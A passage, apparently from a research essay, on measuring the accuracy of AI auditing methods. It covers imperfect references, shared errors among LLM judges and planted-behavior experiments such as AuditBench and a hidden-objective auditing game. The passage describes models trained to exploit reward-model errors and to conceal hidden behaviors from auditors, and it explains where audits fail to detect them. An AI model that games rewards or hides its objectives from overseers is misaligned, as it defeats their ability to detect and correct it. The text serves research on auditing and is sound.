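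If the researchers apply Staquet's formulas with the correct error rates for the reference, they get a sensitivity of 108.1% and a specificity of 102.1%. Both exceed 100% because the reference rejects so few of the auditor's reports, only 35 of the 310 in the table. The reference misses 15% of real causes, so if its errors were independent of the auditor's, it would reject about 46 of those reports on average even if all 310 were correct. The formulas assume this independence, so they can account for only 35 rejections by estimating that the 310 reports contain 324 real causes.

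An impossible value at least warns the researchers that an assumption is wrong. Milder sharing gives no such warning. In 1985 the statistician Vacek described shared errors with a covariance, which Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, use as follows:

P(both tests positive, given disease) = Se₁·Se₂ + covariance

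The covariance is zero if the tests err independently, and it cannot exceed the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product. For the auditor and the reference, that limit is 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12, or 36 of the 300 real causes. They would both miss nine causes by chance alone, and the covariance can add up to 36 more, so they can share between nine and 45 misses. A similar formula gives the limit for false alarms. In the middle rows of the next table, the covariances are one third and two thirds of their limits.

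| Shared misses | Shared false alarms | Measured sensitivity, specificity | After Staquet's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (independent) | 3.5 | 71.6%, 85.6% | 80.0%, 90.0% |
| 21 | 14 | 79.3%, 88.7% | 89.4%, 94.0% |
| 33 | 24.5 | 87.1%, 91.9% | 98.8%, 98.0% |
| 45 (all) | 35 | 94.8%, 95.1% | 108.1%, 102.1% |

With 21 shared misses and 14 shared false alarms, the uncorrected scores are almost right, because the reference's errors lower them about as much as sharing mistakes raises them, so correcting the scores makes them less accurate. With 33 shared misses and 24.5 shared false alarms, the correction makes a mediocre auditor look nearly perfect, and both corrected scores are still below 100%.

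Shared errors can make a test look better or worse than it is, depending on prevalence, as Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) show in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*. If a test and a reference both have 80% sensitivity and specificity and their errors are moderately correlated, the measured sensitivity is too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, and the reverse is true of specificity. The auditor follows the same pattern, with a measured sensitivity of 61% at 5% prevalence and 84% at 70% when the covariances are one third of their limits. Researchers therefore cannot allow for shared errors by subtracting a few points.

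### What the latent class model does with shared errors

Latent class analysis is more vulnerable, because it estimates accuracy from agreement alone. In the example with three auditors, suppose A and B now share 32 misses instead of the 18 expected by chance, and 28 false alarms instead of seven. Their individual accuracies have not changed, and C's errors are still independent of theirs. With unlimited data, a model that assumes independence gives these estimates:

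| Auditor | True sensitivity, specificity | Estimated sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, 90% | 87%, 95% |
| B | 70%, 90% | 76%, 94% |
| C | 60%, 80% | 55%, 78% |

The model assumes that all agreement beyond chance comes from auditors detecting real causes. Because A and B make some of the same mistakes and C does not, it overestimates the accuracy of A and B and underestimates C's, even though its estimates fit the counts perfectly.

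In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes (2005) derived formulas for the three-test estimates, which show that a stronger association between two tests raises the estimated accuracy of both. They then checked the method on 666 people who had taken three hearing tests and whose true hearing status was known.

| | Latent class estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of impairment | 54% | 42% |
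| Sensitivity of the three tests | 84%, 76%, 90% | 66%, 63%, 75% |
| Specificity of the three tests | 87%, 87%, 69% | 60%, 64%, 46% |

All three tests were positive for 207 people. The model gave each of them a 99% chance of being impaired, but only 63% were. Another 162 people were negative on all three tests. The model gave each of them a less than 1% chance of being impaired, but 23% were. Nobody could have discovered these errors from the three tests alone.

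Pepe and Janes also object that researchers often use the method when they have no clinical definition of the disease. An estimated sensitivity then has no clear meaning, because nobody has said what the test should detect. They concluded that one "cannot endorse the results of latent class analysis as being scientific". In the milder journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they ask researchers to justify their assumptions about dependence with a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work.

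The latent class a model finds may not be the condition the tests were meant to detect. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes a study in which 954 graduates of the University of Maryland answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade. According to the latent class model, only 2% of those with a bad grade failed to report it on the first question, but according to the university's records, 26% did. For the third question, the figures were 1% and 25%. Presumably many graduates who concealed a bad grade did so every time, so the model's class was closer to people who admit to a bad grade than to people who got one.

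Audits could go wrong in the same way. If three auditing methods all depend on a language model's descriptions of itself, the latent class may contain only the causes that appear in those descriptions. Each method would then seem very sensitive, even if all three missed every cause that the descriptions omit.

Spencer, extending a 1988 result by Uebersax, shows that this optimism should be expected under fairly general conditions. The main condition is that once a case's latent class is known, its true status gives no further information about the test results. The model's classes are then in effect the ones that make the tests' error rates as low as possible.

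### Choosing a model of the dependence

Accounting for shared errors in the model requires more tests, usually at least four, and a decision about which tests share errors and how. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a wrong decision can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. They also showed that with few tests, measures of fit may not distinguish models that assume different kinds of dependence. Two research teams could then fit the same data equally well and report different accuracies.

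The French campylobacter study is a relatively favorable case, since it had five tests and 623 patients. Asselineau and colleagues fitted three models. One assumed that the tests' errors were independent, one allowed errors shared by all five tests, and one allowed errors shared only by the three immunoassays, which may react to the same proteins. All five tests were positive for 41 patients. The independence model predicted 34.2 such patients, the model with errors common to all tests 42.4, and the immunoassay model 40.2. The first two models were rejected on their fit statistics, and the immunoassay model narrowly avoided rejection. The 82.1% estimate of culture's sensitivity quoted earlier comes from the immunoassay model.

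So five tests were enough to rule out independence, but the choice of model also depended on biology. Two pairs of tests still agreed in ways that the preferred model did not explain. Only 17 of the 32 possible patterns of results occurred, and just ten of those occurred in three or more patients, so the usual significance thresholds for the fit statistics were unreliable and the team had to calculate new ones by simulation. In an earlier conference abstract, *Diagnostic accuracy in the presence of an imperfect reference standard*, Asselineau, Perez and colleagues (2016) noted that researchers rarely do such thorough checks.

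A simulation can show how much the wrong choice of model distorts estimates of accuracy, because the true accuracies are known. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, simulated results for five tests in populations of 300 and 3,000 patients, 20% of whom had the disease. One of their five set-ups had independent errors, two had correlations produced by a single underlying trait, and two had correlations that varied widely from pair to pair. They then fitted three kinds of model. The simplest assumes that the tests' errors are independent. The *latent trait* model assumes that one hidden quantity, such as the severity of the disease, affects all the tests. The *multivariate probit* model estimates a separate correlation for each pair of tests.

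The next table gives the typical error with 3,000 patients. Each figure is the sum of the errors in sensitivity and specificity, in percentage points, and the ranges cover the priors the team tried.

| How the tests really erred | Independence model | Latent trait model | Probit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.9 | 3.3–3.8 | 3.7–5.3 |
| Uneven correlations, sensitivities of 55–70% | 9.3 | 13.3–13.7 | 4.2–6.1 |
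| Uneven correlations, sensitivities of 86–92.5% | 5.6 | 10.3–14.5 | 3.5–5.2 |

Medical researchers have used the latent trait model far more often than the probit model, but with uneven correlations it did worse than the independence model, which ignores the dependence. With sensitivities of 86% or more, the latent trait model's error rose from 7.7 to 10.7 points with 300 patients to 10.3 to 14.5 points with 3,000. The larger sample made the intervals narrower around the wrong values, and fewer than half of the 95% intervals contained the true value. The independence model's intervals were also misleading. In the set-up with lower sensitivities, only 29% of its intervals for sensitivity contained the true value.

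Cerullo and colleagues recommend the probit model. Their comparison somewhat favors it because they used it to generate the uneven correlations and gave every model a reasonably accurate prior for one of the five tests. Auditors would rarely have such a prior for a method of finding natural causes.

### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Measurements on language models suggest that shared errors are large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority vote of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

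k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Better methods of combining the votes, including the Dawid-Skene model, closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated panel.

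Some of these shared errors may come from the dataset rather than the judges. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the 100 people disagreed, and the majority answer may sometimes have been wrong. But differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the gap. Two other language datasets and a task of choosing the better of two answers gave similar results, between 2.0 and 2.5 effective judges.

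A correlation of 0.39 is large enough to distort an audit's results without any warning. The two middle rows in the table of shared misses and false alarms above correspond to correlations of roughly 0.25 and 0.5. If an auditor's and a reference's errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the result would fall between those rows, and the corrected sensitivity would be well over 90% instead of 80%.

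Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. They used 15 open models from five families and five sets of true and false statements. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

Rate of false agreement = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√[p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)]

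Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another way of measuring the models' verdicts, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula helps explain why switching to an auditor from another family reduces shared errors so little. Suppose two auditors each accept 10% of the 700 wrong candidates in the running example. If their errors were independent, they would both accept seven of the same candidates. That number would rise to 30 with a correlation of 0.36, and to 23 with a correlation of 0.26. Halving each auditor's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the number from 30 to 14. Researchers who want a second auditor may therefore benefit more from choosing an accurate one than from choosing one made by a different company.

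Looking inside the models did not make their errors independent either. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations and predict whether the statement it is processing is true or false. The probes lowered false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, but only because they were more accurate. The correlation between errors was about the same for the probes (0.28) as for the models' written answers (0.25).

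Two auditing agents built on the same base model should therefore not count as two separate tests, even if one reads transcripts and the other reads activations. Using different base models would help only a little if both agents read the same transcript, because a plausible but false reason the audited model gives there for its behavior could mislead both. Agents that share a base model with the model they audit could be worse, since Gorbett and colleagues expect errors to be more correlated when one model judges another's output than when both judge fixed statements. Nobody appears to have measured these correlations for auditors that look for causes.

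### Limiting the damage

*Choosing tests that work by different routes* makes shared mistakes less likely in the first place. Culture needs living bacteria and a DNA test doesn't, so few things would make both fail on the same specimen. An auditor could pair an agent that reads transcripts with an experiment that retrains the model without the suspected documents. This costs more than running another agent, and the two methods may measure different kinds of cause. It also relies on a judgment about how the methods fail, since tests from different sources can still make the same mistakes, as Kohli's judges from seven companies did.

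*Modeling the dependence* lets researchers keep tests that share errors. It can remove much of the bias when there are enough tests and a sound reason to expect particular ones to err together, as in the campylobacter study. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated tests whose errors shared an outside influence, and found that ignoring the dependence generally caused little bias when the influence was moderate. Where there was bias, adding a covariance to the model worked well. But the bias can also be very large, as the hearing data show, and researchers without a gold standard can't easily tell whether theirs is small or large.

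With few tests, the estimates depend on prior information. Dendukuri and Joseph analyzed two tests for the parasite *Strongyloides* in 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada. A stool examination found it in 25% and a blood test in 77%. They combined these results with experts' estimates of each test's accuracy and allowed for an unknown covariance between the tests' errors. Allowing for covariance usually widens the intervals around the estimates, unless researchers already know the correlation precisely.

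Knowing the correct answers for certain in a few cases can reduce this reliance on assumptions. According to the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up paper that when even a small percentage of cases had a gold standard result, the estimates hardly changed with the kind of dependence they assumed between tests. But auditors have no gold standard for natural causes, even in a few cases.

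*Reporting results over a range of assumed dependence* requires no extra tests. Suppose researchers observe the second row of the earlier table, with a measured sensitivity of 79.3% and a specificity of 88.7%. They know the reference's error rates but not how many errors it shares with the auditor. If they assume only chance sharing, the corrected sensitivity is 89.4%. Each additional shared error lowers it by about 0.4 points, so 10 more would bring it to 85.2%. At most, about 58 shared errors beyond chance could have produced this table, which would give a sensitivity of 65%. The researchers can report that the sensitivity is between 65% and 89% and the specificity between 84% and 94%, provided that the auditor and the reference share at least as many errors as chance would produce. These ranges are wide, and sampling variation would widen them further. They might still be narrow enough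 to show that one auditor is better than another, but only if the difference is large.

*Listing every possibility* goes further because it does not require known error rates. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that judges who disagree cannot all be right. For example, if two auditors give different verdicts on 30 of 100 candidates, one of them must be wrong each time. Together they have made at least 30 errors, so at least one auditor has made 15 or more, however correlated their errors are.

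Corrada-Emmanuel applies the same logic when there are more than two possible answers. In his example, GPT-4 and a group of human graders each judged 25 pairs of chatbot responses, saying whether A was better, B was better or they were tied. Without needing the correct answers, a program checks all 351 possible combinations of the numbers of true As, Bs and ties, and works out which accuracies are compatible with the grades. No combination allows both graders to have been right at least half the time on all three kinds of answer, so at least one must have fallen short. A comparison with other human experts showed that both had.

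Such an alarm never goes off by mistake, but it does not show which grader is wrong, and it cannot detect an error that both graders make. In the 1,000-pair example, the auditor and the reference make 210 errors in total. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 185 pairs, which proves at least 185 errors. If the auditor repeats all of the reference's errors, they disagree on only 50 pairs, which proves at least 50.

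Gorbett and colleagues use a check that can detect some cases in which models agree but are wrong. They ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. The proportion of claim pairs on which this happens is a minimum for the rate of false agreement, and it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. An auditor could likewise be asked on separate occasions whether renaming the parameters changes the error rate and whether it leaves the error rate the same.

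The check misses consistent errors, so it finds fewer of an auditor's errors the more consistent the auditor's answers are. A model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one passes, because a correct model also accepts one claim and rejects the other. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in written answers, and between 5% and 77% of those between probes.

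## Controlled experiments in which the cause was planted

Researchers who plant a cause in a model know the right answer, so they can count how often an auditing method finds it. Laboratories similarly add a known amount of virus to a blood sample and check whether a new test detects it. But someone still has to decide whether the auditor's answer matches the planted cause, and planted causes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

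### An auditing game with four teams

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it (Anthropic, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025). The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, AI systems that imitate human judgment to score a chatbot's answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 through made-up documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why.

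The remaining five errors tested whether the planting had worked. The model exploited errors that it had only read about and had not been trained to exploit. These behaviors are linked only by the information that reward models favor them. The researchers therefore concluded that the model was pursuing high scores in general, and the evidence for that motive is unusually strong.

All four teams received the model, and three also received a sample of its training data. None of them knew how the model had been trained. After the teams had completed an open-ended investigation, the organizers told them about one of the 52 behaviors and asked for its root cause and for other behaviors with the same cause. A correct answer had to name systematic errors in reward models and include the full list of 52. The three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. The best team needed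 only one researcher working for 90 minutes.

Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 19% and 99%. The result is also limited evidence about natural causes, because the winning teams succeeded by finding the few invented documents that had taught the model about the errors, much as a doctor might find a diagnosis in a patient's chart. The best team located them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can interpret. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text about AI systems with worrying behaviors worked just as well. The documents behind a natural cause may be scattered among millions of others, or may not exist.

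The autoencoder did help in a harder case. Searching the training data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model errors, and switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

### Reading the objective from activations

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested a new tool on the same model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy reconstructs the activation from that text. The researchers train the two copies together to make the reconstruction more accurate. An auditor can then read the text as a description of what the activation contains.

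Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause of a model's odd behaviors. Agents that could use natural language autoencoders succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs without access to the training data. Agents without them succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the autoencoder to the response and found descriptions of known reward-model biases.

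So an auditor can sometimes find a planted objective without finding the documents used to plant it. But the researchers had help that an auditor would lack if the cause had arisen naturally. They trained the tool on the layer of the network where an earlier study of the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained it on a later layer, its descriptions did not mention reward models. Using the earlier study to choose the layer is like choosing the cutoff for a blood test after seeing which patients are ill.

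Every run also examined the same model, so repeating the audit shows how reliably the agent diagnoses that model, but not how many other models it could diagnose.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made all 56 AuditBench models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, which they trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. They planted each of the 14 behaviors in two ways:

- **Demonstrations:** the model learns from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
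- **Documents:** the model learns from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 displayed the behavior.

They then trained the models to keep the behavior secret, also in two ways. One used only examples of answers that reveal nothing, and the other also penalized answers that reveal the behavior. This produced four versions of each behavior.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It had to identify the hidden behavior but did not have to explain its cause. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with plain chat and 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, a second AI writes up to 100 document openings, and the audited model continues them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

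The 58.0% averages very different results. On models trained with documents, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker secrecy training and 82.6% after the stronger. Since half the models learned from demonstrations, its success rate on those must have been about 31%. If three quarters of the models had been trained on documents, the tool would have scored 71% overall.

The tool probably works well on document-trained models because it has them continue documents, as they did in training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before the secrecy training, these models also revealed their behavior in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with 9% for models trained on demonstrations. The stronger secrecy training reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, but the document-trained models remained much easier to audit.

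Nine of the 12 added tools did worse than plain chat on the hardest group, which was trained on demonstrations and then with the stronger secrecy method. None beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The number of runs also makes the averages look more precise than they are. Each set of tools had 896 runs, which would give a margin of error of about three points if the runs were independent. But runs on the same behavior tend to have the same result. With plain chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. For predicting success on new behaviors, the sample size is therefore closer to 14, the number of behaviors, than to 896. If the success rate varies between behaviors with a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error is about 17 points. Comparisons between sets of tools are more precise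 because each set was tested on the same models, but the researchers had used 12 of the 56 models to develop the tools.

### Judging whether a guess is right

Even when researchers know the planted behavior, they still have to rely on an imperfect reference. In AuditBench, an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks the agent's guesses and is instructed to require a specific match. The paper does not appear to give an error rate for this judge.

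Allowing ten guesses increases the risk of a false match. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of wrong guesses, and its errors were independent, it would pass 9.6% of lists that contained only wrong guesses. If it accepted 3%, it would pass 26%. The "any positive" rule in a composite reference increases false positives for the same reason. With a 9.6% false-match rate and a judge that missed 5% of correct lists, the Rogan-Gladen formula would lower the score for plain chat from 35.5% to about 30%.

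Some guesses may also be right without any investigation. If an agent listed flattery, deference, self-promotion and emotional manipulation for every model, it would be right about 4 of the 14 behaviors, or 29%. The real agent did not do this, since it missed deference in most runs and found the animal-welfare behavior in nearly all. But readers need to know what a fixed list of plausible guesses would score before they can judge how much of the 35.5% came from auditing.

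Fraser-Taliente's team calibrated its judge, Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers graded 22 audit reports by hand and revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. They then used those instructions for all the runs. However, agreement on the reports used for tuning may not carry over to new ones. Even 22 matches on 22 new reports would be consistent with an error rate of about 13%.

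Agents without the new tool won less than 3% of the time, so the judge wrongly accepted at most about 3% of their reports. The error rate could be higher for agents with the tool, because their reports quote its descriptions, which sometimes contain invented details that might make a wrong conclusion convincing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also added a rule to the judge's instructions that gives credit for evidence from inside the model, because an earlier version undervalued it. The change is reasonable, but it favors the kind of evidence their tool produces. People who don't know which tools each agent had could grade a new sample of reports to check whether the judge favored the tool.

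### The missing false-alarm rate

Every AuditBench model has a planted behavior, and the agent's instructions say so. They also encourage the agent to submit close to ten guesses if the evidence supports that many, including less certain ones. The score therefore resembles a sensitivity, and nobody knows how often the same agent would report a hidden behavior in a model without one. The four-team game has the same limitation because its only model had a hidden objective.

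AuditBench's appendices do not fill this gap. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often the original Llama model displays each of the 14 behaviors, but they do not report having the agent audit it. They also used a language model to search 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviors that nobody had planted. In 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, the audited model had continued past the end of its answer and written the user's next message. They traced this to faulty training data, corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The other unplanned behaviors that the search flagged appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 new samples. Many suspicious responses in an audit may therefore reflect behaviors that nobody planted. The search does not show how many of them ended up in an agent's final guesses.

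False leads clearly affected some audits. One tool adds a pattern of activations associated with honesty to the model while it answers. Models altered this way often admitted to faults they did not have, and agents investigated those faults instead of the planted behavior. The agents' success rate was 22.3% with this tool, compared with 35.5% with plain chat.

A developer can't interpret a positive audit without knowing the method's false-alarm rate. Suppose a company audits 1,000 models, 20 of which have a hidden behavior, and its method detects 58% of those 20. If the method raises an alarm on 10% of the normal models, the company will get about 12 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 11% of its alarms will be correct. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, 54% of its alarms will be correct.

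Researchers could learn something about false alarms from the existing runs. Each AuditBench model has one of the 14 planted behaviors and lacks the other 13, apart from any that the original Llama model already had. The judge could therefore compare each list of guesses with those 13 as well, giving 728 pairs of a model and an absent behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on three families of models, each with a different planted behavior. They applied the judge for each behavior to the other two families, and false matches were very rare for one auditing tool.

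This check would miss false reports of behaviors outside the 14. To count those, researchers would have to mix unaltered models with the altered ones without telling the agent which is which. They would also have to investigate its reports on the unaltered models, since some might describe real quirks.

### Clear cases and healthy controls

In 1978 the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why many diagnostic tests seemed excellent at first but later proved of little value. One reason was that researchers had tried them on too narrow a range, or spectrum, of patients. For example, an early study of carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein in the blood, found raised levels in 35 of 36 patients with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum, and much lower levels in people without cancer. The test's accuracy fell sharply when researchers tried it on patients with earlier tumors and on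 people with other bowel diseases.

The resulting error is *spectrum bias*, in which a test's measured accuracy is wrong for its intended use because the study's cases were easier or harder than those the test will be used on. Studies that compare obvious cases with healthy volunteers tend to overstate both sensitivity and specificity.

Two reviews measured the effect with the *diagnostic odds ratio*, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number. It is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it is (0.8/0.2) / (0.1/0.9), or 36.

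Lijmer and colleagues (1999) examined 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group reported odds ratios three times as high as studies of ordinary clinical populations (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). An increase of that size could make the test in the example appear to have a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 94%. Rutjes and colleagues (2006) reviewed 487 studies and found an even larger difference, a factor of 4.9, for those that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but that estimate is very uncertain (confidence interval 0.6 to 37.3).

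Experiments with planted causes can have both faults. A planted cause is often like an advanced tumor, because researchers train the model until the behavior is strong and usually give the behavior only one cause. A natural behavior may have several weak causes, so changing one of them in a counterfactual experiment might have little effect. Such experiments would then confirm fewer natural causes than planted ones.

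Wrong candidates may also be harder to reject when the cause is natural. In a planted model, an unrelated phrase usually has no connection with the behavior, so it is easy to reject because changing it does nothing. Such a candidate is like a healthy volunteer in a study of a diagnostic test. In a natural case, a wrong candidate may often occur together with the real cause or slightly strengthen its effect, much as bowel diseases other than cancer can raise carcinoembryonic antigen. A reference procedure tested only on planted models could therefore appear more sensitive and specific than it is on natural ones.

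### How unusual planted models are

Planting a behavior can leave traces that an auditor would not find in an ordinary model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 narrowly trained models. They trained 20 of them to believe false facts, for example about baking, and took the other 13 from earlier research. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the training and averaged the difference between the two versions' activations on the first five tokens (words or parts of words). They then translated this difference into words. For a model trained to love cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

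An auditing agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, because all the training examples share one subject. Mixing in unrelated data mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes also weakened the planted behavior. The method requires access to the model as it was before the training, which an outside auditor may not have.

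Szablewski's team tested how much the planting method matters when the behavior is equally strong. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the models displayed it about equally often. The most realistic method added examples of the quirk to the preference data that the model's developers had originally used. The team also made 96 models by *distillation*, in which a fresh model learns from the outputs of one that already has the quirk.

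They then audited the models with several tools, including an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table gives the average share of attempts in which it led to the correct quirk:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Quirk added to the original preference data | 10.8% |
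| All distilled models | 16.3% |
| Distilled from models trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from models trained on preference data | 5.6% |

An evaluator could therefore report a success rate of 41% or 6% for the same tool, depending on how the models had been made. No simple adjustment can correct for this, because the training methods ranked differently across quirks, tools and base models. Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy that Minder's team tested, was also unreliable. In eight comparisons with the oracle, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and made little difference in four. Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion parameters and deliberately trivial quirks, so the differences may not be the same size for larger models or dangerous behaviors.

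Planting a behavior can also damage a model in unrelated ways. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that many published model organisms follow instructions less well and have less consistent preferences than the models they came from. They also list 11 earlier studies that planted behaviors. All 11 measured the planted behavior, but only four tested whether the model could still hold a normal conversation, and those four did so only in part. Sheshadri's team tested three of its corrected models, which retained 95.4% of the original model's performance on instruction-following benchmarks but sometimes invented facts or wandered off topic.

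Damage may make a model harder to audit. Wang's team retested 19 of Szablewski's models with the logit lens, a simple tool that translates activations into likely words. The tool revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Some models in another published set, trained to decide whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule, had lost the ability to explain their answers at all, so an auditor could not get the useful clue that an undamaged model might have given.

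The relationship also depends on the planted behavior. Among the team's own medical models, those with a racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more medical knowledge, while those with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more chat ability. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the damage caused the differences.

In medicine, using clear cases and healthy controls usually makes a test look better than it is. For auditing methods, the direction of the bias is less predictable. Narrow training data leaves traces that make a planted behavior easier to find, but damage to the model can hide it. Secrecy training also makes the behavior harder to find, and developers do not normally train a model to conceal its accidental quirks. A method could therefore do better on an accidental quirk than on an AuditBench model, and worse on a motive that developed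 gradually throughout training.

### What only planted causes can provide

Despite these problems, planted causes are the only ones an auditor can know with near certainty. Researchers know how many there are, so they can count the ones an auditing method misses. With natural behaviors, a cause that every investigator misses is never counted. Researchers can also repeat an audit as often as they like and score every tool on the same causes.

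Researchers can also change how they plant a cause while keeping the behavior the same, which doctors can't do with a disease. In AuditBench and Szablewski's experiments, the researchers used several planting methods, which let them see how much a tool's score depends on the method. There is some reason to expect a tool to help with natural causes if it beats plain chat on every kind of planted model, but much less reason if it does so only on models trained with documents, as AuditBench's best tool largely did.

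Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several training methods and base models, as well as distilled models, and that researchers match how strongly the models display the behavior. Evaluators should also report results separately for each planting method, since an average depends on how many models of each kind they happened to make. For AuditBench's best tool, the separate results would be about 85% for models trained on documents and 31% for models trained on demonstrations. A tool's success rate on natural causes could still lie outside that range, and measuring it requires testing behaviors that nobody planted.

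## Experiments on behaviors that nobody planted

Developers often find odd behaviors in their models that nobody intended, usually with no record of the cause. Karvonen and colleagues investigated thousands of these behaviors with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), published in August 2026. CHIVE edits the prompt and measures whether the behavior changes. Other researchers have removed suspect examples from a model's training data and trained it again. Neither group can observe the cause directly, so both check for an effect that the suspected cause should produce.

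### How CHIVE investigates a behavior

Karvonen's team ran CHIVE on 4,714 prompts, about nine tenths of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The method has four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and rates how unexpected the behavior in them is. CHIVE keeps behaviors that score at least 3 out of 5 and occur in at least 30% of the answers. For each one, Opus writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behavior in a single answer, and this question stays the same from then on.
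3. An investigating agent makes 5 to 15 different edits to the prompt, some to test its favored explanation and some to rule out others. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a separate language model applies the fixed question to every answer.
4. A judge rates from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. For the evaluation data, CHIVE keeps investigations that average at least 8 over five ratings.

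Each investigation costs about $2, so researchers can afford to run thousands. The screening step took the most manual work. The team reviewed flagged prompts and revised the instructions many times before Opus chose behaviors the team found interesting, so the collection partly reflects the team's taste.

In the randomNum case, where Gemma's original error rate was 26 in 30, or 87%, the agent tried nine edits:

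| Edit | Error rate afterward | Change in points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 | True |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% | 80 | True |
| Rename both to "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% | 77 | True |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% | 70 | True |
| Rename both to "range" and "offset" | 20% | 67 | True |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% | 43 | None |
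| Rename both to "upper" and "lower" | 57% | 30 | None |
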